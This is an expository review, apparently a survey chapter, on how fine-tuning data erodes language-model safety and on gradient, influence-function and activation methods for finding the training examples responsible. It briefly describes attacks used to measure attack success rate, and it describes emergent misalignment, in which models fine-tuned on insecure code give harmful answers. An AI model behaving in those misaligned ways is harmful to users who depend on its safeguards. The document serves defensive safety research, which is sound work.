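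Another of their experiments suggests how much ASR can fluctuate within a training run. They attacked each model every 50 steps by optimising numerical inputs directly instead of searching for words. The law model's ASR was 71.3% at step 300 and 57.5% at step 500. The cybersecurity model's ASR rose from 57.5% at step 350 to 70.0% at step 500, where it equalled LAT-Harmful's and slightly exceeded CB-Harmful's 68.8%. This attack already succeeded on 62.5% of requests before fine-tuning, which left less room for differences between the models. Someone who used only this attack might not have noticed that the harmful data were dangerous.

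The main results give one ASR for each dataset and attack, without repeated training runs. The spread between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found suggests how many runs a comparison might need. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and each dataset gets *k* runs, the standard error of the difference between two datasets' averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

Their widest range, nine points across five seeds, suggests a σ of about 4 points. At that σ, a difference of 1.7 points, like the one between engineering and law, would need more than 40 runs on each dataset to reach twice its standard error. If σ were 1 point, three runs on each would be enough. The gap of more than 20 points between cybersecurity and LAT-Harmful would be clear after one run on each with either σ.

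### Properties that move together

More runs would reduce the noise, but no analysis of the dataset ranks can show whether response length or repetition matters. The six datasets rank in exactly opposite orders for response length and response diversity, so the two rank correlations with ASR must be equal in size and opposite in sign, here 0.714 and −0.714. Diversity here is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, which tends to fall as a text gets longer because common words recur.

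The same difficulty affects classifiers that detect malicious prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that a simple classifier using features from a language model's activations could identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Of the 50 features most useful for detecting malicious prompts, 28% were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. Most of these came from datasets whose prompts all belonged to one class. Pandey and colleagues' collection is divided in the same way, with two openly harmful datasets and four harmless ones.

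Pandey and colleagues went beyond correlation with causal mediation analysis, which asks whether one variable affects another through a third. Let *X* be a dataset property, *M* a change inside the model during training, and *Y* the ASR. In its simplest, linear form, the method fits two equations:

$$M = i_1 + aX + e_1$$

$$Y = i_2 + c'X + bM + e_2$$

The product *ab* is the property's indirect effect through the internal change, and *c′* is its remaining direct effect. Both can be interpreted causally only if no other variable affects more than one of *X*, *M* and *Y*.

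Whether a dataset is openly harmful could affect response length, internal change and ASR. Suppose harmful datasets have long responses, change the model's internal representations more and raise ASR, while length itself has no effect. If length and internal change indicated harmful content equally well and almost perfectly, the equations would still give length an apparent effect on ASR and falsely identify internal change as the mechanism for about half of it.

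The measurements behind the analysis make this a realistic concern. Drift, the change in the model's hidden representations from one checkpoint to the next, was 0.0065 for CB-Harmful and 0.0014 for LAT-Harmful at the first checkpoint, but below 0.0003 for every other dataset. Early drift therefore separates the same two datasets from the rest as response length does. By step 500 the order had changed, with Alpaca at 0.0026 and both harmful datasets near 0.0001, so a conclusion about drift may depend on the checkpoint. The other measurement, the overall size of the LoRA weights, still separated the two harmful datasets from the rest at step 500.

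An analyst could add a variable for openly harmful content to the second equation, but would then have to estimate four coefficients from six datasets. The effect of length would have to be estimated from differences within the harmful and harmless groups, and the differences in ASR among the four harmless datasets are hard to distinguish from noise.

The correlations do not explain the choice of properties either, since the mediation analysis includes prompt length, whose correlation with ASR was −0.246 (p = 0.32), but leaves out response length. A property can have an indirect effect without an overall correlation if its direct effect is in the opposite direction. However, the law, engineering and cybersecurity datasets all have much longer prompts than Alpaca and the two harmful datasets, so prompt length here also indicates technical or professional material.

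In the first version of the paper, Pandey and colleagues removed the 20% of examples with the most suspect values of a property, retrained the model and attacked it with PEZ. They did this for six properties in two datasets. For cybersecurity, each of the six removals lowered ASR from 22.5% to 21.25%. The paper reports this as a 5.56% reduction, or one request out of 80. For CB-Harmful, removing examples by response length cut the number of answered requests from 47 to 43, and removing them by prompt sentiment cut it to 40.

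This design suits the question better than comparing averages because it compares examples from the same dataset. But none of the retrained models had a random fifth of its examples removed, so the drop might be due to the smaller amount of harmful data. Confirming a difference of four requests would also require several seeds.

### Holding more of the experiment fixed

Researchers can learn more from comparing whole datasets if they build the datasets for that purpose. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety training holds up less well when its data resembles the later fine-tuning data. The researchers kept the fine-tuning data the same and varied the safety training data.

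They started with Llama-2 models that had no safety training and taught them to follow instructions. They took the safety training data from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts with responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They measured how similar each example was to the later fine-tuning data by comparing a model's internal representations of the two. They then trained one model on the most similar examples, one on the least similar and one on a random selection, using either 1,000 or 5,000 examples for each. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on one of four datasets: Alpaca, SAMSum (conversation summaries), 100 list-style examples from Alpaca, or 100 openly harmful examples.

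After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the 13-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies to 80.3% of test requests with the 5,000 most similar safety examples, 76.3% with a random selection and 70.0% with the least similar. Without an additional defence, the least similar examples gave a lower rate than the most similar ones in 15 of 16 comparisons across both model sizes, all four fine-tuning datasets and both amounts of safety data. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on openly harmful data, where the rate was 69.7% with the least similar examples and 67.0% with the most similar.

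Because all the safety examples came from one pool and the selections were the same size, differences in source and size cannot explain these results. The study is therefore much stronger evidence than a correlation across six unrelated collections. However, in the 13-billion-parameter models with 5,000 safety examples, the average harmfulness before fine-tuning was already 16.7% for the most similar selections and 10.3% for the least similar, so part of the later gap probably existed from the start. On Alpaca, the random selection of 1,000 examples did worse than both other selections for both model sizes, whereas it would be expected to fall between them if similarity had a steady effect. Choosing examples by similarity may also change their topics, lengths or formats.

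Hsiung and colleagues can therefore claim that the relation between two datasets matters, at least for selections made in this way. Their comparison does not show which safety examples made the difference. The most similar selection may contain a few hundred useless examples and thousands of ordinary ones, or all of its examples may be slightly less effective.

Fraser and colleagues compared Dolly with a random subset of Alpaca of the same size, 14,624 examples. They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, using the same training method. After one pass through this self-written version of Dolly, the model was safer than before fine-tuning, although its safety later fell slightly below the original level. The training process alone therefore cannot explain the much larger loss of safety caused by the original answers.

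The two sets of answers differ in novelty, but the small model's answers probably also differ from Dolly's human-written ones in length, style and accuracy. The datasets were matched on number of examples, but Dolly contains more tokens, so fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on it cost $37.95, compared with $17.42 for the Alpaca subset. Fraser and colleagues advise changing only one variable at a time, which researchers can only approximate with naturally occurring datasets.

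### Safety and capability together

All of these comparisons assume that a higher ASR means a more dangerous model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail. The researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five benign datasets, with four LoRA settings for each. Four of the datasets had answers that a program could check, so the researchers could measure whether the models had learned the task.

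The ARC dataset consists of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. After Qwen-4B was fine-tuned on it, the model's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 86.9%. On a set of 1,840 unsafe requests, the share of replies that an automated judge called harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But models trained on such data often answered the safety questions in the same short format. The judge labelled many of these incoherent replies unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone with an unsafe request.

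The correlation between mean length and measured harm would be misleading here because very short training answers can raise the measured harm rate by damaging the model's ability to write. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, replies with high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a language model, tended to receive higher harm ratings. They recommend reporting the perplexity of a model's replies alongside every safety score.

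Their results also include a counterexample to the pattern in Pandey and colleagues' data. Among the four datasets with checkable answers, the science reasoning set has the longest answers, averaging 339 tokens. Llama-8B's harmfulness rate was 5.1% before training on that set and 3.6% after. The rate was 7.8% after training on a set of yes-or-no questions whose answers averaged four tokens. Four datasets are too few to show that long answers are safe, just as six were too few to show that they are dangerous. But a developer who used mean length as a general warning sign would have ranked these two datasets in the wrong order.

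The length of training and the choice of test can also change the order of the datasets. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, so the datasets that look safest early in training may not be the ones that look safest later. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-8B was safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. Between the first and fifth passes, the smallest model trained on Alpaca gave a smaller share of harmful replies but complied with a larger share of requests.

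Pandey and colleagues checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The harmless datasets changed the scores by less than half a point, and the harmful ones lowered them by about two points. This makes a general collapse in ability unlikely, but a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model still writes coherent replies.

More recent measurements also suggest that one number is not enough to show what fine-tuning has changed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared publicly available fine-tuned models with their originals on general ability, safety, cybersecurity and excessive refusal. The largest overall loss was in general ability, which fell by more than nine points in both the Llama and the Qwen models. Scores for excessive refusal improved by 2.6 points on average in the Llama models but worsened by 20.1 points in the Qwen models. A fine-tuned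 model that refuses nearly everything would have a very low ASR, so a comparison based on ASR alone would favour the dataset used to fine-tune that model.

### Choosing between whole datasets

Averages are appropriate for some decisions. A developer choosing between two complete customer-service datasets can fine-tune a model on each and compare the resulting models' safety and ability, without identifying any harmful examples.

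Averages can also help when training on every candidate would take too much compute. Hsiung and colleagues propose that companies offering fine-tuning keep several models with different safety training. When a customer uploads data, the company would pick the model whose safety data is least similar to the customer's. This works only if average similarity reliably predicts which model will be safest after fine-tuning.

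*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to forecast a dataset's effect before any training. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time before fine-tuning on either of two benign datasets. For the dataset without safety-related topics, the forecast was 52.10% and the result was 44.85%. For the dataset with such topics, the forecast was 47.25% and the result was 41.85%. The forecasts ranked the two datasets correctly but predicted increases of 11.35 and 6.5 points, when the actual increases were 4.1 and 1.1. With only two datasets, a random guess would get the order right half the time, so a developer would want many more comparisons before relying on the method.

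A convincing test would treat each dataset as one data point, leave out each in turn, predict its ASR from the others, and compare the errors with those of a simpler rule. In Pandey and colleagues' data, the simpler rule is whether a dataset contains openly harmful requests. This rule already separates the two dangerous datasets from the other four, and mean response length does not reliably help in choosing among those four.

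A useful warning sign can stop working once people act on it. Suppose long responses happen to come from reckless sources, and suppliers shorten them to pass a developer's length check. The datasets would look safer by this measure, but they would still come from the same sources, and the shortened responses might do as much damage as before.

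## Scoring examples by their gradients

Comparing whole datasets doesn't show which examples made the model less safe, and retraining the model without each example in turn takes too much computation. Gradients can be used to estimate each example's effect with much less. The gradient of an example's loss has one number for each of the model's weights, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. A researcher can therefore calculate how training on an example would change the weights and check whether that change makes unsafe answers more likely.

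### One training step

Suppose a model with weights θ takes one step of gradient descent on a training example *z*, with learning rate η:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta)$$

Let *z*\* be a harmful request paired with an unsafe answer. Its loss is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss near θ as a straight slope, gives

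$$\ell(z^*;\theta') \approx \ell(z^*;\theta) + \nabla \ell(z^*;\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

Substituting the training step for θ′ − θ leaves

$$\ell(z^*;\theta) - \ell(z^*;\theta') \approx \eta\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla \ell(z^*;\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, which is the simplest form of gradient similarity. Training on *z* makes the unsafe answer more probable if the right-hand side is positive and less probable if it is negative.

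He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this derivation to search benign data for examples that weaken safety. These examples need not resemble harmful text. They suggest that training on an ordinary answer formatted as a numbered list may lead the model to begin its replies to harmful requests with a first step instead of an apology.

Two earlier methods are based on the same dot product. TracIn (Pruthi and colleagues, 2020) sums it over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. LESS (Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient similarity to pick instruction data that should help with a small set of target examples. A simplified version of LESS by He and colleagues computes gradients only at the start of fine-tuning.

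### The influence function

A score based on a single gradient step leaves out the other training examples, whose loss rises more for some changes to the weights than for others. The influence function instead estimates an example's effect after the model reaches a new optimum.

Its derivation starts from a model whose weights minimise the average training loss *J*, so that the gradient of *J* is zero. Giving example *z* a little extra weight *w* moves the minimum to a point where

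$$\nabla J(\theta_w) + w\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta_w) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to *w*, at *w* = 0, shows how fast the weights move:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dw} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z;\theta)$$

For any behaviour φ that varies smoothly with the weights, the chain rule then gives the influence:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw} = -\nabla\phi(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta)$$

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that removing one of *N* examples corresponds to setting *w* to −1/*N*. The estimate needs no retraining because every quantity in it comes from the current model.

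*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. An extra push from one example shifts the weights only a little in directions of high curvature, because even a small move there makes the model noticeably worse on the rest of the data. The same push shifts them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying an example's gradient by the inverse Hessian accounts for this by shrinking the gradient in high-curvature directions and stretching it in flat ones.

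A model with two weights is enough to show the difference this makes. Let φ be the loss on an unsafe answer, with gradient (1, 1), and let the curvature be 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Example A has gradient (2, 0), and example B has gradient (0, 1).

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| With the inverse Hessian | 0.5 | 1 |

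By dot product, A looks twice as dangerous as B. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths of the gradients, so the two examples tie because both gradients point 45 degrees away from the target. The inverse Hessian divides A's contribution of 2 by 4, so B scores higher. The influence function also has a minus sign, so the actual values are −0.5 for A and −1 for B, which means that extra weight on either example lowers the loss on the unsafe answer.

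Suppose training continues from the optimum with slightly more weight on one example. The dot product describes the effect at the start of this training, and the influence function describes the effect at the end. With more weight on A, the loss on the unsafe answer falls in proportion to 0.5(1 − e<sup>−4s</sup>), where *s* is the learning rate times the number of steps. With more weight on B, it falls in proportion to 1 − e<sup>−s</sup>. A has the larger effect until *s* reaches about 0.61, after which B does. Fine-tuning often lasts only a few passes through the data, so the right ranking for a real run may lie somewhere between the two methods' rankings.

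### Approximating the curvature

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. The Hessian can also have zero or negative curvature in some directions. If the second weight in the example above had a curvature of −0.5, B's score would change from 1 to −2, and B would look protective instead of dangerous.

Researchers usually deal with negative curvature by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative. They also add a constant to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. Damping also affects the ranking. In the example, A and B both score one third with a damping of 2, and A is ahead again with any larger value. A heavily damped influence function ranks examples almost exactly as the dot product does.

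The remaining problem is the size of the curvature matrix. K-FAC, an approximation developed to speed up training, first ignores curvature that links one layer to another, so each layer has its own matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and so 16.8 million weights, that matrix still has about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC then replaces it with two matrices of 16.8 million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. This second step is exact only if the inputs and the output gradients are statistically independent.

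EK-FAC corrects part of K-FAC's approximation error. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one from the data, whereas K-FAC multiplies two separate estimates. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses EK-FAC to find and suppress toxic training examples in models with billions of weights. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reduces computation further by tracking only the multilayer perceptrons in each transformer block.

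Hong and colleagues tested whether more accurate curvature gives better scores. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, retrained them about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data, and checked how well each method predicted the order of the results. The exact Hessian generally did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, its layer-by-layer version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. In an eight-layer network trained for 100 passes, going from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 58% of the error in the curvature. Every method did worse in deeper networks, which is discouraging for language models with dozens of layers.

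The benefit is less clear in language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) found no clear improvement from EK-FAC's correction in GPT-2-type models and used plain K-FAC. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) used cosine similarity for most of its models because it was much faster than EK-FAC and largely agreed with it.

### Safe and unsafe references

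All of these scores need a measure of the target behaviour that has a gradient. ASR has none, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count of harmful replies the same, so researchers use the loss on a reference set of chosen answers instead.

He et al. averaged the gradients of ten requests about illegal activities, each paired with an unsafe answer. After removing openly harmful content from Alpaca and Dolly by keyword, they ranked the remaining examples by how close their gradients were to this average. To test the ranking, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked examples and, separately, on the 100 lowest-ranked. Each result is an average over five seeds and 520 harmful requests.

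| Dataset | References | ASR, highest 100 | ASR, lowest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Unsafe only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Unsafe and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Unsafe only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Unsafe and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

The method failed when it used only unsafe references. The examples furthest from the unsafe answers did at least as much damage as the closest ones, when they should have been the safest. The ranking was clearly wrong on Dolly. On Alpaca it may have been uninformative, because the gap between the two groups is small compared with the variation between seeds.

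The researchers then added safe answers to the same ten requests and ranked each example by

$$g(z)\cdot g_{\text{unsafe}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

where *g* stands for a gradient and the two references are averages. This time the ranking worked on both datasets. Random sets of 100 examples gave an ASR of 13.0% for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly. The top Alpaca examples, at 66.5%, did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave 65.8%.

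He et al. suspect that some confounding factor distorted the first ranking. The formula suggests how this could happen. It equals the dot product of *g*(*z*) with the difference between the two references, so anything the safe and unsafe answers have in common cancels out. Suppose the unsafe reference is (1, 5) and the safe one is (−1, 5). The second number might reflect something about the shared requests, and only the first distinguishes a harmful answer from a refusal. An example with the gradient (1, −1) scores −4 against the unsafe reference alone, and one with (−1, 1) scores +4. After subtracting the safe reference, the scores are +2 and −2. The first ranking put the two examples in the wrong order because the shared component was larger than the one that distinguishes harmful answers from refusals.

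Sindlinger and colleagues also needed a contrast when they traced grammatical knowledge to training sentences. For two of their four constructions, they could reliably find the relevant sentences only by comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one. Paulo and colleagues build the contrast from the fine-tuned model's own replies. They sample ten answers to each test question, have a judge rate them, and weight each answer's gradient by how far its rating is from the average for that question. This largely cancels out what all ten answers share, such as being in English or giving advice.

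The choice of references also affects which examples rank highest. With the references on illegal activities, 45 of He and colleagues' top 100 Alpaca examples were requests for lists, and they later tested this pattern by rewriting answers as lists. With references on hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversion problems, and training on the top 100 gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 40.2%. In one comparison, cutting the number of unsafe references from ten to five lowered the ASR for the top 100 from 54.8% to 17.1%, while the ASR for the bottom 100 stayed near 6%.

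These experiments show the effect of training a model on only 100 selected examples. Removing those examples from the full dataset could have a different effect, because thousands of others might do the same damage. Training on all of Alpaca gave an ASR of 34.6%, and the selection experiments don't show what the ASR would be without the top 100.

The examples transferred to other models, with smaller effects. He et al. chose them using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on them gave an ASR of 43.3%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 48.8% and 34.2%.

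### Checkpoints, length and compression

Gradients change as the model learns, so a score also depends on the checkpoint. He and colleagues compute their scores before fine-tuning, which lets a developer filter the data in advance. Paulo and colleagues use the last checkpoint, when the model already shows the unwanted behaviour and it is too late to prevent it in that run. A raw dot product at the end of training can also understate an example's earlier effect, because the example's gradient is small once the model has learned it well.

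The length of an answer can also distort the scores. When He and colleagues used raw gradients, short answers ranked highest and the rankings made little intuitive sense. One likely reason is that the loss was averaged over tokens. If the gradients of different tokens point in unrelated directions, the size of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so a 4-token answer would have a gradient five times as large as that of a 100-token answer. If the loss were a sum over tokens instead, the longer answer would have the larger gradient.

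He et al. solved this by scaling every gradient to the same length, which turns the dot product into cosine similarity. They also computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer, because the opening usually shows whether a model is refusing. But scaling discards real differences in how strongly examples affect the model, as it did for A and B, and it doesn't always remove the effect of length. Sindlinger et al. also scaled their gradients, and 22% of the top training examples for factual questions in one of their models were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place and a date. They attribute this to the scaling, which makes a single mention of a name count for more in a very short text.

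A researcher might score a dataset, find that the top examples are unusually short, and conclude that short answers weaken safety, even though the scoring method would have ranked short answers first in any dataset. Running the same method with an unrelated target behaviour would help to detect this error. If short examples still ranked highest, their high ranking in the original test would be little evidence that short answers weaken safety.

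Finally, researchers must compress the gradients, because storing billions of numbers for each example is impractical. The usual method is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers to produce a much shorter list. This preserves dot products on average, but for two nearly perpendicular gradients, projecting to *k* numbers adds an error of about 1/√*k* to their cosine similarity.

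The differences that matter can be smaller than the error introduced by projecting gradients to fewer numbers. He and colleagues measured an average similarity to harmful data of 0.05 for Alpaca's list examples and −0.04 for random examples. A projection to 256 numbers has an error of about 0.06, which could hide such a difference for a single example, while a projection to 60,000 numbers has an error of 0.004. *LoRIF* reports that larger projections give better scores, but that reading the stored gradients from disk then takes most of the time. By storing the gradients more compactly, LoRIF reduces storage by up to a factor of 20 and works on models with up to 70 billion weights.

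### Scoring a million examples

In October 2026, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues introduced a simpler version called SimpleLoRIF in *Follow the Gradient*. They used it to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in 61 minutes on eight H100 processors, or about 32 examples per second per processor.

Much of the saving comes from computing gradients for only the last four transformer blocks. Gradients are calculated backwards from the output, so the calculation can stop after four blocks. For each linear layer in those blocks, the gradient is a sum over tokens of products between the layer's inputs and its output gradients. SimpleLoRIF projects both to 32 numbers before multiplying them, which produces a 32-by-32 matrix without ever forming the full gradient. It then approximates this matrix by the product of two vectors, *u* and *v*, which cuts the storage from 1,024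 numbers per layer to 64. The similarity of two examples is

$$s(z, z^*) = \sum_{\ell} (u_\ell \cdot u^*_\ell)(v_\ell \cdot v^*_\ell)$$

where the sum runs over the layers. The researchers dropped LoRIF's curvature correction because they needed only a ranking. This reasoning is incomplete, since curvature can change the ranking too, as it did for A and B. They computed the Tulu 3 gradients with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and compared each example with clusters of 43,469 unsafe responses from a public safety dataset. Removing the top fifth of the examples produced a filtered dataset, SafeTulu, for retraining other models.

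Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing how well different numbers of blocks predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training. They measured accuracy by AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen newly solved problem scores higher than a randomly chosen problem from the rest. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two blocks gave 0.65 and four gave 0.684, while six or eight added little. The choice therefore rests on moderately accurate predictions about mathematics, and the best number of blocks for safety could be different.

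They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, using the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples from the original experiments. They collected harmful answers to ordinary questions from models fine-tuned on the insecure code, then scored each code example by its average similarity to those answers. Insecure code tended to score higher than secure code, with an AUC of 0.604 for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and 0.865 for a Mistral model with 24 billion. The code and the harmful answers have almost nothing in common on the surface, so shared vocabulary or topic does not easily explain these results, especially the Mistral one.

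The result depends heavily on the checkpoint. Before the insecure-code fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, so a developer who scored the data in advance would have learned almost nothing. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the connection appears only once the model is misaligned. But familiarity may also contribute, because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, and gradients for familiar text differ from those for new text. Scoring insecure code that the model had never seen would help to separate the two explanations.

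The source of the harmful answers matters too. When the researchers used the fine-tuned Qwen model to compare the code with harmful answers written by Mistral, the AUC fell to 0.247. The secure example scored higher in about three quarters of the pairs, so a filter based on the scores would have removed mostly secure code. With Mistral's gradients and Qwen's answers, the AUC was still 0.832. Larger models did not reliably improve the results. Among Qwen models without the insecure-code training, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

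The AUC in this test measures how well the scores separate two groups whose effects earlier experiments had established. Even a high AUC would not show that the scores rank the insecure examples correctly among themselves. A harder test would use the insecure code with an educational framing, which did not cause misalignment.

### Disagreement with retraining

The oldest objection to influence functions is that neural networks violate their assumptions. These assumptions are that the loss is convex, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and that the model has reached that point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before the model reaches any of them. In 2020, Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining and called the estimates fragile, because their accuracy varied with the network's width and depth, the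 strength of its regularisation and the choice of test example.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the source of the disagreement. They deleted one training example at a time, 20 in all, from several kinds of network, and split the gap between the estimate and the retrained model into five parts. The first three come from what the estimate describes:

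- It concerns a model that continues from its trained weights, while retraining starts again from the beginning.
- Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- Retraining an unfinished model also improves it in ways that have nothing to do with the deleted example.

The other two parts are calculation errors. One comes from treating a curved response as a straight line, and the other from inverting the curvature only approximately. In most networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the other gaps.

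Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give an accurate answer to a different question. They call its exact answer the proximal Bregman response function, which gives the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta_s,x_i)\big) - \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

Here θ<sub>s</sub> are the trained weights, *f* gives the model's predictions and *D* measures how far the new predictions are from the old ones. The resulting model does worse on example *z* but keeps its other predictions and its weights close to the originals. Across five image classifiers, influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with this quantity, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch.

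*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which extended the method to models with about 50 billion weights, adopts the same interpretation. This interpretation is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it only partly helps a developer who is deciding whether to delete examples before fine-tuning. The developer wants to know how the retrained model will behave, and the estimates did not predict that in the image classifiers.

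Results should be better in fine-tuning for two reasons. First, every run starts from the same chat model, so retraining is less likely to end at an entirely different minimum of the loss than when it starts from random weights. Second, part of the disagreement comes from noise in the retraining itself. Hong and colleagues report that Mlodozeniec and colleagues traced much of the apparent error to random variation between training runs.

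Averaging over seeds or removing examples in groups reduces that noise. Koh and colleagues found that influence functions rank the effects of removing groups quite well, but can be far wrong about the size of each effect. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, however, the linear approximation became much less accurate as the share of deleted data grew. A score may therefore be good enough to choose which fifth of a dataset to remove, but still predict poorly how much ASR will fall.

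### Doubts about large language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they mostly do not. In the experiment closest to safety filtering, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on 20 harmful examples mixed with up to 230 benign ones from Alpaca. For harmful responses, they then checked whether each method ranked a harmful training example as the most influential.

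With 20 benign examples in the mix, the gradient methods were right between 82.5% and 95% of the time. With 230, the raw dot product was right 0.1% of the time on Llama-2. LiSSA, which approximates the inverse Hessian step by step, was right 0.3% of the time, and DataInf, a faster approximation designed for LoRA, was right 7.3% of the time. On Mistral, the three methods were right 10% to 21% of the time. Comparing the models' internal activations instead gave the right answer at least 96% of the time on both models.

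Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones and did not measure the effect of each. The assumption is sound for the group as a whole, since ASR on Llama-2 was 0.48% after training on benign data alone and 90.48% after training on the mixture, so the failure is real. The 0.1% rate is far below the 8% expected from choosing at random, yet harmful examples filled about 13% of the top 20 places, slightly more than chance. This pattern suggests that one or two benign examples with very large gradients came first for nearly every query. Scaling the gradients can fix this kind of problem.

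The researchers give three explanations for the poor results. The first is that damping makes the inverse Hessian nearly the same in every direction, so it adds nothing to the dot product. They prove that this holds for most directions when only a few have curvature, which they expect in models fine-tuned with LoRA. But with the Gauss-Newton matrix, the gradients of the training examples lie entirely within the directions that have curvature, so the inverse Hessian can still change the ranking unless the damping is strong. LiSSA may be a poor test of this because, as Bae and colleagues note, stopping it early has the same effect as extra damping. This could explain why its results were so close to the plain dot product's.

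Their second explanation is that nobody can say exactly when a fine-tuned model has converged. The accuracy of the gradient methods rose and fell during training, which is consistent with other evidence that the choice of checkpoint matters.

The third explanation is that changes in the weights do not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on benign data moved its weights by a distance of 0.13 and raised ASR by 0.24 points, while harmful data moved them the same distance and raised ASR by 90.71 points. These figures do not count against influence functions, which depend on the direction of the change as well as its size. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about what one would expect if their weights had moved at right angles to each other, and an influence function uses the behaviour's gradient to distinguish such directions.

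Li and colleagues did not include EK-FAC in their tests. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC did poorly on Pythia-2.8B, a fairly small language model, where shared words accounted for much of the influence. Repeating the calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. The comparison was informal and searched only 400 training examples, so there may have been few relevant ones to find. Paulo and colleagues found more stable scores in fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between different seeds of the same model.

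In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues reported the most controlled test so far. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then removed every sentence that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact and trained the models again. If the first model had learned the construction and the second had not, the removed sentences must have taught it, and a good method should find them. They counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set.

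K-FAC did best on all four constructions, reaching 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", about 50% for two other constructions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". No method exceeded 35% for facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. An ordinary keyword search found the reflexive sentences every time, so gradients are not always the best tool for finding relevant text. The experiment used one seed for each model and tested grammar and facts, so its figures may not carry over to the safety of fine-tuned models.

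Many of the high-scoring sentences from outside the removed set were related to the construction, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself", so a high score for such a sentence is not necessarily an error. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues that tested this indirect evidence by retraining. Removing the most influential sentences that lacked the target construction lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random.

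## Scoring examples by activations and by content

A developer can also score training examples without computing gradients, either by rating how harmful each text looks or by measuring the model's activations on it, which are the numbers each layer computes for each token. Both methods usually take much less computation than an influence function, but neither directly calculates how training on the text would change the model.

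### Rating the text

Content classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard estimate the probability that a request and its response are unsafe. Averaging these ratings over a dataset gives an aggregate property, like mean toxicity. Keeping a separate rating for each example avoids the averaging problem, but the rating still describes only the text. Testing whether examples rated more unsafe do more damage to a model's safety requires training on them.

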